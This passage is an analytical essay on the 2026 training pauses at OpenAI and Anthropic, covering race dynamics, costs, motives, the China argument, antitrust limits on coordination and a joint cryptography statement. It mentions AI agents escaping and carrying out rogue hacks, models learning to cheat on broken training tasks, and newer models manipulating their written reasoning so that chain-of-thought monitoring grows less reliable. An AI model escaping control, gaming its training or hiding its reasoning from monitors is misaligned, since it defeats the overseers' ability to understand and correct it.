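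OpenAI gave more details on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Forlini (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

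Then, on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some training too.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and cybersecurity tests of them |
| For how long | Two weeks | Several weeks for the training |
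| Still on hold at the announcement | Its largest planned run, and much of its work on Astra | Some high-risk training tasks |
| What went on | Smaller training runs and work on products | Lower-risk training |
| Announcement | August 18 | August 31 |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models. But Anthropic says it paused only the riskier tasks on which those models practise.

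Anthropic had probably already halted some of this training when it argued in mid-August that it didn't need to pause. The two are strictly compatible, because it argued that its models had not become too capable for it to continue safely, and it stopped the risky exercises to install better monitoring. But anyone at OpenAI who relied on Anthropic's public statements would have thought that Anthropic was training as usual.

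OpenAI stopped some training without any assurance that its closest rival would do the same, which is unexpected for a company in a tight race. Anthropic kept quiet about its own pause until most of the training had resumed. Neither waited for proof that the other had stopped, so the summer did not show how a developer would respond to such proof. That response would distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

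Anthropic had also slowed some of its work in the spring, before the incidents came to light. It was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and took some researchers off building models. It stopped developing most new features, and in June it released the best model in the world.

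The freeze may even have helped, because a model that trains on a broken task can learn to cheat instead of doing the work. Repairing the task can make the model both safer and more useful. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Anthropic's later pause fits that assumption better, because it held up models while engineers built monitoring.

### Did anyone take advantage?

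The pause evidently did not leave OpenAI short of new models. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its warning about the model and 16 days after it announced that its largest run was on hold. Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on September 8 that it already had a stronger model and had used it to prove one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

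On September 1, two days before Astra came out, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had paused, still had the top two scores on the index. Nothing that Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers released in August came within four points of either.

Models take months to build, so a rival that sped up in August might not have had a new one ready until the autumn. Google narrowed its gap in October with Gemini 4 Argon. It may have rushed the release to exploit the pauses, but it probably began work on the model long before them. Anthropic was in the best position to benefit from OpenAI's caution, and the headline of Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) suggests that it tried. But any competitor would court customers, whether or not the race had a finish line.

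Damage from such a short pause would have been too small to show up in the index anyway. The index's top score rises by about 14 points a year, so losing two full weeks of progress would put a company about half a point behind, which is less than the margin of error. A company would have to stop completely for about 11 weeks to fall three points behind. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, for much less time.

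The direct costs were also modest, as far as outsiders know. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the breach. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, so it took in $15 million in under four hours. But the estimate leaves out the engineering work and the delayed research, which OpenAI says came at "great cost".

A pause of the same length would set a developer back much further if AI were improving faster. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that keeps going for two weeks gains about 9% in the length of task its AI can do. If they doubled every two weeks, the rival's AI could handle tasks twice as long by the end of the pause. Developers would therefore find it hardest to stop when the signatories of the July letter expect to need a slowdown.

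OpenAI paused training again in late September, after another incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made over the summer had not been enough. OpenAI led by only about two points at the time, and Anthropic had drawn level by late October. Anthropic might have caught up even without the pause, since the lead had been moving between developers for years.

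The second pause strengthens the conclusion that OpenAI's leaders did not think two weeks could decide who would control AGI. If they had, they would hardly have stopped training twice in about two months. They may still have believed that the race had a finish a year or more away. Pachocki, for one, expected AI to take over more and more of its own development within the next few years.

### Other reasons to stop

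The pauses would be better evidence if the companies had stopped purely because they were worried about the next model. But both had just had embarrassing accidents, and some of what they did was repair work, which a company can do without deciding to slow its AI development. Because the accidents came so close together, the two companies might well have stopped at about the same time even if neither had paid any attention to the other.

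Politicians were also putting pressure on developers. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, called for mandatory rules. The Trump administration had already shown that it could interrupt sales. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects the government to intervene may prefer to stop on its own terms.

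Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A long pause would have hurt the share sales because investors want growth, but another break-in during the offering might have hurt them more. Nolan thought the two companies were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to lose customers to each other. If that is right, the rivalry helped cause the pauses.

OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Few people can build frontier models, and some of them care a great deal about safety. Losing a group of them to Anthropic could set OpenAI back by more than two weeks.

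Each of these motives made pausing easier. The summer's pauses therefore show that a developer will stop for a short time when it has several good reasons to, but not that one would stop for six months, before any accident had happened, because it had found something worrying while testing a model that customers were eager to buy.

### The case for slowing, and the reply about China

Pachocki gave his reasons for slowing down in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6, 2026. Developers train a model with enormous computing power and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one by one, and the results sometimes surprise them. They can reward it for behaving well in situations they have thought of, but they have no reliable theory of how it will behave in others.

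They therefore have to watch what their models do. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. If this continues, OpenAI will understand each new model less well than the last, even though each will be able to do more harm.

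Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. He also points out that advances in safety have often come from general progress in AI, so stopping everything would delay safety research too. He wants developers to go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce common standards, and until those exist he hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace".

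Elsewhere in the essay he explains that OpenAI steers its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He doubts that the field as a whole should speed up this research. If AI development is a race, a chief scientist would likely hold both views. He would prefer that everybody slowed down, but he keeps his own company moving because the others have not.

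Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to pause because China would not. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Even if he is right about what China would do, his argument applies only to long pauses. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese model has been at least four months behind the best American one since 2023. A two-week pause would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead, while a six-month pause could use up all of it.

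A long American pause might also slow Chinese developers somewhat, since they learn from the models that American companies release, but it would not stop them. The July signatories accepted that no country would want to slow down alone, so they asked for an international effort. Some experts have suggested a treaty like those on nuclear weapons, which let each side check that the other is complying. Bessent's argument is a reason to want such checks, unless he thinks China would refuse any agreement.

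Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than companies deciding case by case. The pauses were neither predictable nor verifiable. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop and when to restart, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own blog posts. Because Anthropic was silent in August, even a rival that wanted to match its restraint would not have known about it.

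Adler also wanted companies to use the extra time to build the controls he thought were still missing to prevent accidents. OpenAI's second pause, about a month after it announced the first, suggests he had a point. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, similarly argued that pacing should give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay them by a fixed number of weeks.

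### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

By September, several industry leaders had proposed ways to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei suggested an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body to review models before launch. Either would give developers a reason to be careful with products, but a check that applies only at release would not restrain a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers. The July signatories worried most about automated research, which a company could do with an unreleased model. Pachocki's standards would apply during development, so they would address that problem if anyone could enforce them.

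The companies can't simply settle the matter among themselves. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back what they sell, much as it stops them from fixing prices. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this law might prevent a coordinated pause.

Amodei acknowledged the difficulty on September 12, in his essay calling on developers to pace the frontier. He thought the government should mediate safety discussions between companies, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Musk and Hassabis also replied, agreeing with Amodei.

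Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the chief rivals in AI illegally agreed to move more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which made their customers' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July and cite a statement in which senior employees gave "intense competitive pressure" as the reason nobody could slow down alone.

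The plaintiffs object to private agreements to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. Their position is more reasonable than it may sound, because companies allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could also agree to delay a cheaper one. But competition discourages developers from slowing down alone, and they risk a lawsuit if they slow down together, even though that would hurt each of them less. Even a weak case could make their lawyers nervous, so legal caution, as well as rivalry, may partly explain why the summer's pauses were separate.

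A federal waiver might not remove the risk either. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's website, describes a joint comment in which the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed special exceptions for particular industries in the rules on how rivals may work together. The comment was about competition policy in general, but they would probably oppose an exception for AI too.

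If the government ordered every developer to slow down, the companies would not need to reach an agreement or trust one another. But President Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The accord that six companies signed with the White House later that month covered safety controls but not the speed of development. In November, OpenAI was still asking for common limits while both it and Anthropic released new flagship models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* had already accused the laboratories of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train and release models.

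### The joint statement of December 5

OpenAI and Anthropic did act together in December, on a narrower matter. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On December 5 the companies published a joint statement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls rare. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had restricted access to the research and would not publish their methods. Both planned to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended, to encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

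OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but recommended that others switch sooner too (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). They were also working with the Trump administration. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements as an effort to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

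Both companies gave something up by keeping quiet, since a famous scientific result attracts staff and investors. Anthropic's shares had risen days earlier partly on news of its work on encryption. But joint secrecy is much easier to maintain than a joint slowdown. Anthropic would know within minutes if OpenAI published an attack, but might not find out for months that OpenAI had secretly restarted a training run. Neither company fell behind by keeping quiet, because both already had such findings. The government also wanted secrecy, whereas it had not shared the companies' wish for slower development.

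The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is close to Bessent's reason for refusing to pause. They announced no pause in the research, but used this point to argue that everyone should repair their defences before somebody else finds the same weaknesses.
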